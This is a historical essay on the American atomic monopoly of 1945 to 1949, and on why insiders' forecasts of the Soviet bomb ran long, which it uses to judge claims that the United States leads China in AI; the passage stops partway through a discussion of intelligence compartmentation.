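# What the history of nuclear weapons teaches about leads in AI: information monopolies and misjudged timelines

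## The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the AI lead it is compared with

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, a period historians call the American atomic monopoly. It began with a test explosion in the New Mexico desert and ended with a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, which came sooner than most of the American government's advisers had thought likely. Officials and executives now often compare the bomb and the project that built it with artificial intelligence (AI). American companies train the most capable AI systems, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals.

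Much of the history of the atomic monopoly is about factories, although most people know it as a story about physicists. The factories matter when judging how long a rival needed to catch up.

### What a bomb took

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes it. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered fission in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once. A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful, but it also releases neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in what physicists call a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of this in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain it. Hahn's discovery made the idea easy to reach. According to *Lessons from the Development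 of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), three other physicists reached it independently within about a week of the news. By the end of April 1939, a French team had published the key measurement in *Nature*, and the *New York Times* had run an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions.

The main difficulty was getting the material. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in mass. More than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. There were two ways to get from natural uranium to a bomb.

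One was to separate the uranium-235 from the rest. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to exploit a difference in mass of little more than one per cent. They forced uranium gas through barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, or bent beams of uranium atoms in a magnetic field. Each pass separated very little, so the plants repeated the process on an enormous scale. By Ord's figures, each bomb used about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain some 70 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb itself was fairly simple once the material was available. An explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and together they were large enough to explode.

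The other way was to make plutonium. A nuclear reactor sustains a steady chain reaction. It can run on natural uranium if a moderator, such as very pure graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons, which makes further fissions more likely. Some of the neutrons instead enter uranium-238 nuclei, which then turn into plutonium. Plutonium can also sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it is easier to obtain than uranium-235 because it is a different element from uranium and chemists can extract it. But plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early, and a gun brings the pieces together too slowly to prevent a fizzle. The designers therefore had to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once with precisely shaped explosives, a technique they called implosion.

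The United States pursued both ways at the same time and had spent $1.83 billion by August 1945, about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. In Ord's breakdown, 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the separation plants were, and 20% to Hanford, Washington, where the plutonium reactors were. He puts all scientific work at 8%, with 4% for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and 4% for research elsewhere. About two thirds of the total went to construction. Physicists needed to solve each problem only once, but the plants had to process tonnes of uranium to produce kilograms of explosive, using methods nobody had tried at that scale. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people.

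The 8% measures what the science cost, and Ord himself warns that cost understates the difficulty of insight. First-rate scientists' salaries were a small expense, but no country could have found many more such scientists during the war. A scientific mistake could also set a program back badly. German physicists mismeasured the quality of graphite as a moderator, never found the mistake, and had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. After the war, small Soviet and American teams used engineering techniques that already existed to get centrifuges to separate uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Part of the American spending on factories was therefore due to being first and in a hurry, and a later entrant would not necessarily have to spend as much.

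### From the Manhattan Project to Truman's announcement

In August 1939 Szilard arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. A small and badly run committee then spent about $15 million over three years. Serious work began in September 1942, when the Army put a general in charge and the project received top priority. This was the start of the Manhattan Project in the strict sense, and the next three years cost more than a hundred times as much as the previous three. Britain and Canada took part, and many of the scientists were refugees from Europe.

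Five names recur in any account of what Washington then believed about its lead:

- Leslie Groves, the general in question, was an Army engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he ran the whole project.
- Vannevar Bush, also an engineer, headed the government's wartime research office and reported to Roosevelt on the bomb.
- James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's deputy.
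- J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed Los Alamos.
- Szilard worked on the first reactor, pressed his colleagues early on to keep their results secret, and in July 1945 organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on known terms.

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the monopoly from Trinity to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a period of four years, one month and thirteen days, or 1,505 days. The monopoly is three weeks shorter if counted from Hiroshima, when the rest of the world learned that a bomb was possible.

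The Soviet government did not announce its test, but American aircraft were already collecting air samples over the northern Pacific, and technicians found radioactive traces on the filters from one flight. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, this was the American detection system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. On 9 September the director of central intelligence gave President Harry Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity, which listed an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis (Burr). Truman therefore did not know for at least eleven days that the monopoly had ended.

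Truman told the public about the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. In his statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces in full, he insisted that his government had always taken a foreign bomb into account. He cited a November 1945 declaration in which he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had emphasised that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Yet by Gordin's account the news shocked nearly everyone, even those whose forecasts had been about right. Both accounts can be true, because the 1945 declaration, as Truman recalled it, held that the monopoly could not last, and people who agree on that may still disagree by fifteen years about when it will end.

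### Leads and milestones

A *milestone* is the specific achievement that a forecast or claim is about, such as a first test, a stockpile of a given size, or a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems). A *lead* is the time between one actor reaching a milestone and a rival reaching it. A *monopoly* lasts as long as only one actor has reached the milestone. Nobody can measure a lead until the rival reaches the milestone, so any earlier figure for it is a forecast.

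The definitions matter because the length of a lead depends heavily on the milestone, even between the same two countries. Ord gives the years in which the first five nuclear powers developed the fission bomb, the fusion or hydrogen bomb, and the intercontinental ballistic missile. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. An intercontinental ballistic missile can carry a warhead to another continent. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

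| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China | US lead over the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 1 year |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | 1 year |

If the United States had assumed that its four-year lead over the Soviet Union on the fission bomb was typical, it would have been badly wrong about the next two weapons, the fusion bomb and the missile. The order of countries can also change. France was four years ahead of China on the fission bomb, but a year behind on the fusion bomb and fourteen years behind on the missile.

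The table's entries are less firm than they look. Ord is unsure of the Soviet date for the fusion bomb. The 1953 device used fusion but drew most of its power from fission, and the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb followed in 1955, which would make the American lead three years instead of one. Britain's 1968 missiles were Polaris missiles bought from the United States, so that entry shows when Britain had the weapon, not when it could build one. For the other missiles, Ord does not specify whether the year marks a test flight or a weapon ready for use, and the two could give quite different leads. The table also gives only calendar years, so a difference of "one year" can mean anything from a few days to nearly two years.

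People in the late 1940s who predicted when the Soviet Union would "have" the bomb seldom said what they meant by that, so two advisers who both answered "five years" could be predicting different events. Gordin lists the possible meanings: knowing how to make a bomb, running a reactor, producing the explosive material, testing a device, building a stockpile, or being able to hit the American heartland.

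### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called its *weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using vast amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can design or manufacture. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most keep the weights of their best models to themselves. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download.

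*Transformative AI* means AI that would change economies and the balance of power about as much as the largest technological changes in history. Whether today's systems are close to that is a matter of dispute, but President Donald Trump talks as if they were. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". The Reuters report of the speech, in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, describes the two countries as the dominant players in AI development. Washington tries to preserve its advantage by restricting China's access to the most advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as that of the H200, a processor from the American company Nvidia, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes.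 ("SI" stands for superintelligence, a word that the Trump administration now uses for AI in general. Elsewhere it usually means AI that far surpasses people in every field.)

Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence at a summit of Pacific economies on 19 November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, had argued in July that AI should not be one country's solo performance. Trump's claim of a lead "by a lot" is impossible to check because he named no milestone on either occasion.

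Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, was more specific in an interview for NDTV's *US vs China AI War*. He put the United States ahead in the science and in the largest models, and China ahead by about six months in open-weight models. This is one executive's impression, and IBM publishes open-weight models itself, so he has an interest in arguing that the West should invest more in them. Still, his comparison resembles the French and Chinese dates in Ord's table, in that each country is ahead by a different measure.

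AI also has no equivalent of the Trinity test, a single event after which everyone agrees that the technology exists. American forecasters in 1945 got it wrong even though they had to consider only one rival and one technology, which they already fully understood. Gordin thinks their task was much easier than predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in all areas), because nobody can yet specify what such a system would be like.

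### Who makes the comparison

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons cites both in a September 2026 War on the Rocks article on the merits and limits of the analogy. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' data and computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

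Others use nuclear history as a warning. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that a race to superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive strike by a rival such as China. Their model was the Cold War nuclear stand-off, in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). In China, a Global Times editorial, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), objected that treating AI as a nuclear weapon assumes that only a technological monopoly brings security. Some commentators reject the parallel outright. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (Altman heads OpenAI) does so because the American government ran the bomb project, while private companies run AI.

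The American officials compare AI with the crash programme of 1942 to 1945, and Schmidt compares it with the later decades, when both sides had large arsenals. Both largely pass over the four years in between, when only the United States had the weapon and had to guess how long that would last. Those years are the closest match for the position it claims in AI today. Anyone who plans to rely on such a lead has to judge how long it will last, what it is good for in the meantime, and whether the people with the most inside knowledge are the right ones to ask.

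## Forecasts of the Soviet bomb and how far off they were

Between 1945 and 1949, Americans in and out of government predicted when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb, with answers from two years away to never. Nearly all of them expected it too late. Their errors ranged from months to more than fifteen years.

The table below lists the forecasts by date. Gordin collected most of them from testimony, letters and the press. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports the forecasts of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) reports what Groves published in 1948 and what Truman believed. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* gives the range for September 1945, which came from the project's own experts. The entries for May 1945 concern the Interim Committee,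 a group of political, military and scientific leaders who met that summer to discuss policy on the bomb.

If a forecaster gave a number of years, the implied date is that many years after the day of the forecast. "Mid-1953" is treated as 1 July 1953. The last column shows the difference between the implied date and the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, rounded to the nearest month.

| Forecaster | Date | Access to secrets | What the forecaster said | Implied date | Error |
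|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some at the Interim Committee | 31 May 1945 | High | 3 or 4 years to catch up | May 1948 to May 1949 | 1 yr 3 mo to 3 mo early |
| Groves | 31 May 1945 | Full | 20 years | May 1965 | 15 yr 9 mo late |
| Experts cited by Patterson | Late Sept 1945 | High to full | 4 to 20 years, without American help | Sept 1949 to Sept 1965 | 1 mo to 16 yr 1 mo late |
| Groves | 28 Sept 1945 | Full | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | Sept 1952 to Sept 1955 | 3 yr 1 mo to 6 yr 1 mo late |
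| Groves | 9 Oct 1945 | Full | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | Oct 1950 to Oct 1965 | 1 yr 1 mo to 16 yr 1 mo late |
| Szilard | 18 Oct 1945 | Partial | Perhaps 6 years | Oct 1951 | 2 yr 2 mo late |
| Groves | 29 Nov 1945 | Full | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, more likely 20 | Nov 1960 to Nov 1965 | 11 yr 3 mo to 16 yr 3 mo late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 10 Dec 1945 | Limited | Perhaps 2 years to work out the science | Dec 1947 | 1 yr 9 mo early |
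| Vandenberg | 18 Apr 1946 | Limited | Secret for no more than 5 years | By Apr 1951 | Within his limit |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | High or partial | 5 years | 1951 | About 2 yr late |
| CIA | 31 Oct 1946 | High | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 mo to 4 yr 4 mo late |
| CIA | 1 June 1947 | High | January 1950 at the very earliest | Jan 1950 or later | At least 4 mo late |
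| CIA | 15 Dec 1947 | High | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 1951 or later | At least 1 yr 4 mo late |
| Oppenheimer | 14 Apr 1948 | High | Not for a long time to come | None given | Test came 16 mo later |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1 May 1948 | High | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | May 1952 to 1970 | 2 yr 8 mo to over 20 yr late |
| Groves | June 1948 | Full | Over 10 years from Japan's surrender, even with all the blueprints | Aug 1955 or later | At least 6 yr late |
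| CIA | July 1948, repeated to 24 Aug 1949 | High | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Mid-1953 | 3 yr 10 mo late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | 23 July 1948 | High | By January 1951 | Jan 1951 | 1 yr 4 mo late |
| William Laurence, journalist | 6 Nov 1948 | Partial | About 4 years | Nov 1952 | 3 yr 2 mo late |
| Truman | Undated, reported | Full in principle | Never | None | No finite error |

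### Two errors worked out

Groves told the Senate on 29 November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need twenty years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 3 years and 9 months later. His forecast was more than five times the actual wait and missed by 16 years and 3 months.

In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, which was 3 years and 10 months after the actual test. This error was much smaller than Groves's in 1945, but the CIA was also forecasting over a shorter period. It expected the bomb in about five years and the test came in 14 months, so its estimate was about 4.3 times too long. In proportion, that was little better than Groves's estimate, although the analysts had nearly three more years of evidence.

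The error in calendar time measures how many years of safety a government wrongly counted on. The ratio of forecast to actual time is fairer to someone who had to forecast further ahead. By that ratio, Szilard did best among those who named a single number of years before a congressional committee. He said six years when the bomb was just under four years away, so his forecast was about one and a half times the actual time. Laurence's forecast of four years, made in November 1948, was nearly five times the actual time.

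American forecasts mostly did not improve with time. Szilard in 1945 and Bethe and Seitz in 1946 all pointed to 1951. In 1948, Compton and Laurence pointed to 1952 at the earliest, and the CIA to 1953. Of the 1948 forecasts that named a date, only the British committee's was closer than Bethe and Seitz's had been.

### What Groves assumed

Groves gave three of his estimates within about two months in the autumn of 1945, under different conditions. At the War Department on 28 September, he said the Soviets would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge, provided they ran the work efficiently and had German scientists. He thought the industrial problems would take them five years with a major effort, or seven to ten years at normal peacetime emphasis. The meeting notes Gordin quotes don't make clear whether the three years and the five would overlap. With overlap, a major Soviet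 effort could have succeeded by about September 1950; if the industrial work had to wait for the science, the date becomes September 1953. Gordin treats the whole statement as a ten-year estimate.

In October Groves told the House of Representatives that a great power starting with no particular ideas would need 5 to 20 years to build a bomb, depending entirely on how all-out its effort was and how far it neglected security. In November he told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years, assuming complete secrecy.

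So Groves had changed the case he was describing between September and November, and had not necessarily doubled his estimate. The lower end of his October range was only 13 months later than the actual test, closer than Szilard's figure. Soviet leaders did go all-out, but they also kept strict secrecy, and Groves gave no separate figure for that combination in October. By June 1948, 14 months before the test, he no longer gave a short estimate. He wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day the war ended.

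### What other insiders expected in 1944 and 1945

Some well-placed people doubted from the start that the monopoly could last. On 19 September 1944, ten months before Trinity, Bush and Conant told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that a free country could not keep the secret for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Within days Bush learned that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had discussed postwar atomic relations without consulting him. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the president had thought the matter "only part way through".

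On 30 September Bush and Conant sent Stimson a longer memorandum. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, describes it as an attempt to disabuse senior officials of the idea that Britain and the United States could keep a monopoly after the war. Two historians he cites, Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, trace it to the two men's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that such a monopoly could be kept. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, adds that Bush and Conant most feared a secret arms race. Neither Burr nor Wellerstein attaches a number of years to the warning, so the memorandum is not in the table. It still places Bush and Conant among those who expected the monopoly to be temporary.

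The disagreement surfaced at the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May 1945, where some of those present reportedly thought the Soviet Union would catch up in three or four years. Groves said twenty. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, he believed the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. If the report of the meeting is right, the estimate of three or four years was the best forecast in the record, made before anyone had exploded a bomb, and Groves's was one of the worst.

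The next day the committee questioned executives of the companies that had built and run the American plants. Their answers, as Houghton reports them from the minutes, were about factories:

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like the one at Hanford, even with the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse said that with German help they might have a pilot plant for magnetic separation in nine months, but would need at least three years to get the full plant running.
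- James Rafferty of Union Carbide allowed at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant (the kind that forces uranium gas through barriers) if they lacked American knowledge, including five years for the barrier alone.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no number. He doubted that Soviet industry could make equipment precise enough.

Houghton calls all four dismissive of Soviet industry and writes that Groves grew more confident of his twenty-year estimate as he listened. But their figures give it little support. A country needs only one working route to a bomb, so the shortest times matter most, and Bucher's and Carpenter's implied that plants would be operating between 1948 and 1950. According to Atomic Archive, the committee concluded from the same testimony that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Groves had also consulted a DuPont official, G.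 W. Read, by telephone on 21 May. Read told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant, which is much closer to what Groves went on to say.

In a memorandum in late September, Patterson told Truman that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the work had no doubt that Russia could make bombs unaided within four to twenty years. He concluded that American control would last twenty years "at the outside", and he argued for an agreement with Moscow to head off an arms race. A range that wide could support almost any policy. The first Soviet test came a month before even the earliest date in the range, counting from the date of the memorandum.

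### The CIA's estimates, 1946 to 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first forecast the Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on several Soviet weapons programmes. It estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and have a stockpile by 1956. The analysts admitted that they had very little evidence and that any estimate of Soviet production over ten years was educated guesswork at best.

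In June 1947 the analysts tried to work out the earliest date the Soviets could have a bomb. They judged that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and that in the worst case the Soviets would advance from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding 31 months to 1 June 1947 gave the analysts January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit". The first Soviet test came four months before that. The error was small, but a lower limit is supposed to hold even when the central estimate is badly wrong.

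The American pace was itself a reasonable guide. Gordin puts the Manhattan Project at three and a half years. Adding that to August 1945 gives February 1949, six months before the Soviet test. The analysts misjudged how far the Soviets had come by 1947, largely because of what they believed about Soviet uranium.

Six months later, on 15 December 1947, they judged Soviet progress to be slower. They thought a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951, and declined to name a probable date. By July 1948 they had named mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. They repeated both dates to the secretary of defense that September, and for the last time in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

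Steury, a member of the CIA's history staff, concludes that the estimates became "more precise but less accurate", meaning narrower but further from the truth. The 1946 estimate was a four-year range with no most likely date. Its middle, the start of 1952, was 2 years and 4 months too late, and its earliest date was only four months too late. By 1948 the analysts had narrowed the range to a single most probable date, which was 3 years and 10 months too late. The additional work had made the estimate a year and a half less accurate, measured from the middle of the first range. Readers would also have had more reason to trust the 1948 estimate, since people usually take a narrower estimate as a sign of better knowledge.

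Steury's description fits the most probable date better than the earliest date. The earliest date moved from 1950 to 1951 and back to mid-1950, and it was too late each time. One office produced all the papers, and each revised the last, so they are not independent forecasts. The office also gave the subject little attention. Steury counts about 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

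Later accounts sometimes confuse the CIA's earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb with its most probable date. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, writes that the American consensus on the "earliest probable date" was 1953, and that the Soviets built the bomb in half the predicted time. But 1953 was the CIA's most probable date, and never the earliest it considered possible. Counting from 1945, the Soviets did take half the time predicted by the most probable date, four years instead of eight.

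### Did more access go with longer estimates?

Gordin concludes from the forecasts that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter, less informed guesses were more accurate. If people with more access generally gave longer estimates, that would be a reason to distrust the best-informed people on how long any technological lead will last, including AI developers on their own leads. The accuracy of the shorter guesses adds little to this reason, because nearly everyone expected the bomb too late and anyone who named an earlier date was almost bound to be closer.

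Groves knew more than anyone and gave some of the longest estimates. Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where the first reactor ran, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one for a long time, a forecast he called "a bad guess" at his security hearing in 1954.

Vandenberg sat on the Senate's special committee on atomic energy and was present when Groves testified on 28 November (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). Groves gave the committee his estimate of fifteen to twenty years the next day, but less than two weeks later Vandenberg wrote that Russia could work out the science in perhaps two years.

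Other cases do not fit this pattern. Bush and Conant supervised the whole effort from Washington and thought secrecy could not protect the monopoly for long. People with high-level access gave the estimate of three or four years mentioned at the Interim Committee. Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, joined Seitz in estimating five years. Laurence, a journalist, gave about the same date as the lower end of Compton's range. The CIA is hard to place because Gordin counts it among those outside the project's inner circles, but Steury reports that many of its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers who had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section.

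Truman's forecast of "never" should not count as evidence for Gordin, though it would be the most extreme case in his favour if only access mattered, because a president can ask to see anything. Truman had no technical reason for the forecast, and Patterson had told him in writing that the monopoly would almost certainly end within twenty years. Houghton sets the remark beside Truman's reported puzzlement in 1949 at how "those Asiatics" had built the bomb, which suggests that he based his forecast on his opinion of the people rather than on the engineering.

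All the very long estimates based on technical knowledge came from insiders, but insiders also gave short ones. The sample is only about a dozen forecasters, many of whom had talked to one another. Access was also correlated with profession, since Groves built large plants and most of those with short estimates were physicists. Institutional interest influenced estimates too. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured a short timeline and the Navy a long one, and each could find data to support its view.

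Above all, the forecasts can be checked against only one event, the first Soviet test. Had it come in 1955, Groves's September estimate would have been right and Szilard's wrong by about four years, though the reasoning on both sides would have been the same. Groves's error shows that secret knowledge does not guarantee a good estimate, but a single outcome is not enough to show that such knowledge makes estimates longer.

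### What the forecasts were forecasts of

The errors in the table are calculated as if each forecaster meant a first test. This is often a guess, because most forecasters didn't say which milestone they meant. Gordin calls this the problem of specification.

Forecasters who named different years might have agreed about Soviet progress, because they were predicting different milestones. Vandenberg gave the Soviets two years to work out "this atom science". Soviet physicists had begun on the science in the middle of the war, so he may have been roughly right about that milestone, even though the table lists his forecast as 21 months too early. The Interim Committee's estimate of three to ten years was for a lead in production facilities. The CIA's first estimate was for a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile in 1956. Those two milestones are at least three years apart, which is more than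 the difference between Szilard's date for the bomb and the CIA's.

The conditions attached to forecasts cause the same trouble. Patterson's experts assumed no American help, and Groves in 1948 assumed a full set of blueprints. In March 1946 a committee appointed by the secretary of state considered what would happen if the United States disclosed certain information to a country already capable of building bombs within five years. The committee, which oversaw the board that drafted the American plan for international control of atomic energy, estimated in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Famous Trials) that disclosure might save such a country as much as a year. It assumed the five years for this argument and did not offer them as a forecast for the Soviet Union, though a hurried reader could easily have taken them for one.

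"Five years" was also the most popular answer, but the date it implied kept moving. Gordin observes that people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. It meant the autumn of 1950 when said in the autumn of 1945, but the summer of 1953 by the summer of 1948. Each repetition sounded like confirmation of the earlier forecast, though it actually pushed back the predicted date. The agreement was also comforting because many well-informed people seemed to have reached the same result, though their reasons were often different and sometimes contradictory.

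Gordin sees the same habit in the CIA's dates of September 1948, since mid-1950 is five years after the first explosions and mid-1953 is five years after the estimate. Other CIA estimates make this less convincing. The agency had already given 1953 as the latest year in its range in October 1946, when it was seven years away, and it still gave mid-1953 in August 1949, when that was less than four years away. The analysts were badly wrong, but they did not keep moving the date back as time passed.

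## How concentrated knowledge distorted the estimates

Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else in Washington, yet some of his forecasts were among the worst. One possible reason is that so few people held the relevant facts that nobody else could correct his errors. An *information monopoly* exists when a few people hold the facts a decision depends on and the people making the decision cannot check those facts. If they can send someone to look, or ask a second person who knows, there is no information monopoly, however few people hold the facts.

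A country's monopoly on a weapon can end while a few people within that country keep a monopoly on information. When the Soviet test ended the American atomic monopoly, a president who depended on a handful of officials for information about Soviet reactors still depended on them just as much the next day.

Keeping the dimensions of a bomb from the public does not harm a forecast as long as the forecaster's critics inside the government can see what it is based on. Officials may also keep secrets without having anything to cover up. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers (a secret history of the Vietnam War), debated this by email with Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists. In the published exchange, Ellsberg and Aftergood (2013), Aftergood argues that honest people can disagree about whether to classify a document,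 and that abuse of classification is not the norm. If he is right, an information monopoly can arise without anyone hiding a mistake.

Expertise alone does not create an information monopoly. The president of DuPont knew far more about building a plutonium plant than the secretary of war did, but the secretary also consulted Westinghouse and Union Carbide.

By this definition the United States had only half an information monopoly on the question of the Soviet bomb. As Gordin puts it, any forecast was a judgement about how hard a bomb is to make and how capable the Soviets were. Groves alone had seen every part of the answer to the first question. Nobody in Washington had the facts on the second, so officials had to guess. The United States had no agents on Soviet soil. In 1949 the CIA began to train former Soviet citizens and drop them back in by air, but the Soviets caught and shot almost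 all of them. A few did send reports, but the Americans suspected them of having changed sides.

### The American plants as a yardstick

Houghton calls Groves's error a classic case of *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival will do something the same way you did, and at the same pace. The hearing of 1 June 1945 shows how easily this happened. Stimson asked the four industrialists how long the Soviet Union would need to reproduce what their own companies had built. That is a different question from how long it would need to get a bomb, which none of them was well placed to answer.

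Houghton reports from the minutes that their reasons were all about American plants. Carpenter said that DuPont had finished Hanford 27 months after receiving the basic plans, with the help of 10,000 to 15,000 other companies. His estimate of four or five years for the Soviets was about double DuPont's time. White listed the special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels that his plant in Tennessee had needed. Bucher pointed to spare parts and precision tools. Rafferty's gas diffusion plant contained more than five million of the delicate barriers that separate isotopes.

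Rafferty also estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years without American knowledge, but at least three if they obtained everything about the plant and its barriers, by espionage or otherwise. Groves was at the meeting, but three years later he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that even a full set of blueprints would not have got the Soviets a bomb within a decade.

His argument in the article relied largely on the quantity of paper. The diffusion plant alone had taken 12,000 construction drawings, 15,000 sheets for erecting pipes and 50,000 for ordering materials. Blueprints for the rest of Oak Ridge would cover about 500 acres, and the combined plans would weigh over 230 tons. He added that Soviet scientists would probably waste a couple of years searching them for a trap. These figures fairly measure how much American firms had to write down while they built several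 kinds of untried plant at once, but they are little help in estimating the work for a country that needed only one kind and could choose which.

Mirror-imaging does not by itself make an estimate too long, however. If Groves had assumed that the Soviets would match the American pace from August 1945, he would have predicted a date slightly too early for their first bomb. He assumed instead that they would build the same plants much more slowly. According to Houghton, he based this on the failure of German industry to support a bomb and on what American businessmen told him. The DuPont official he telephoned, Read, was generalising from an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow, where Read said the workers had let the machinery "pound itself to death".

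Other people in the same secret programme as Groves saw the mistake at the time and drew the opposite conclusion. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum advising the government not to use the American experience as a guide to anyone else's progress. Oppenheimer passed it on to Washington. The first bomb had come six and a half years after the discovery of fission, but a country that already knew the bomb worked could skip much of the laboratory work. The scientists thought another country would very probably have the bomb "within a few years".

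### Knowledge in separate boxes

Groves had run the wartime project by *compartmentation*, dividing secret knowledge so that each person saw only the part needed for his or her work. By Gordin's account, even Compton and Oppenheimer had access to different parts of what Groves knew.

After the war the intelligence agencies also became isolated from one another, from rivalry and neglect as much as from caution. Houghton describes the process in detail. On 20 September 1945 Truman closed the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence service, and split its staff between the State Department and the War Department. The Central Intelligence Group, which succeeded it in January 1946, had no budget or staff of its own. A year later the cabinet secretaries who supervised the group divided intelligence subjects among the departments. State took political intelligence, and the Army and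 Navy each took their own field. Scientific intelligence went to "each agency in accordance with its respective needs", so no agency had a duty to collect it for the others. The National Security Council repeated the arrangement almost word for word in January 1948, after the CIA had been created.

The CIA's estimating office was supposed to combine whatever intelligence it received. But in January 1949 a congressional task force under Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had helped draft the law that created the CIA, found that the military and the State Department were failing to share information with the agency. The agency's own offices did not share much with each other either. A month after the Soviet test, Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's new scientific intelligence office, complained that the agency's secret collectors worked under "a fallacious concept of operational security". They withheld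 useful reports from his analysts and did not let the analysts tell them what to look for.

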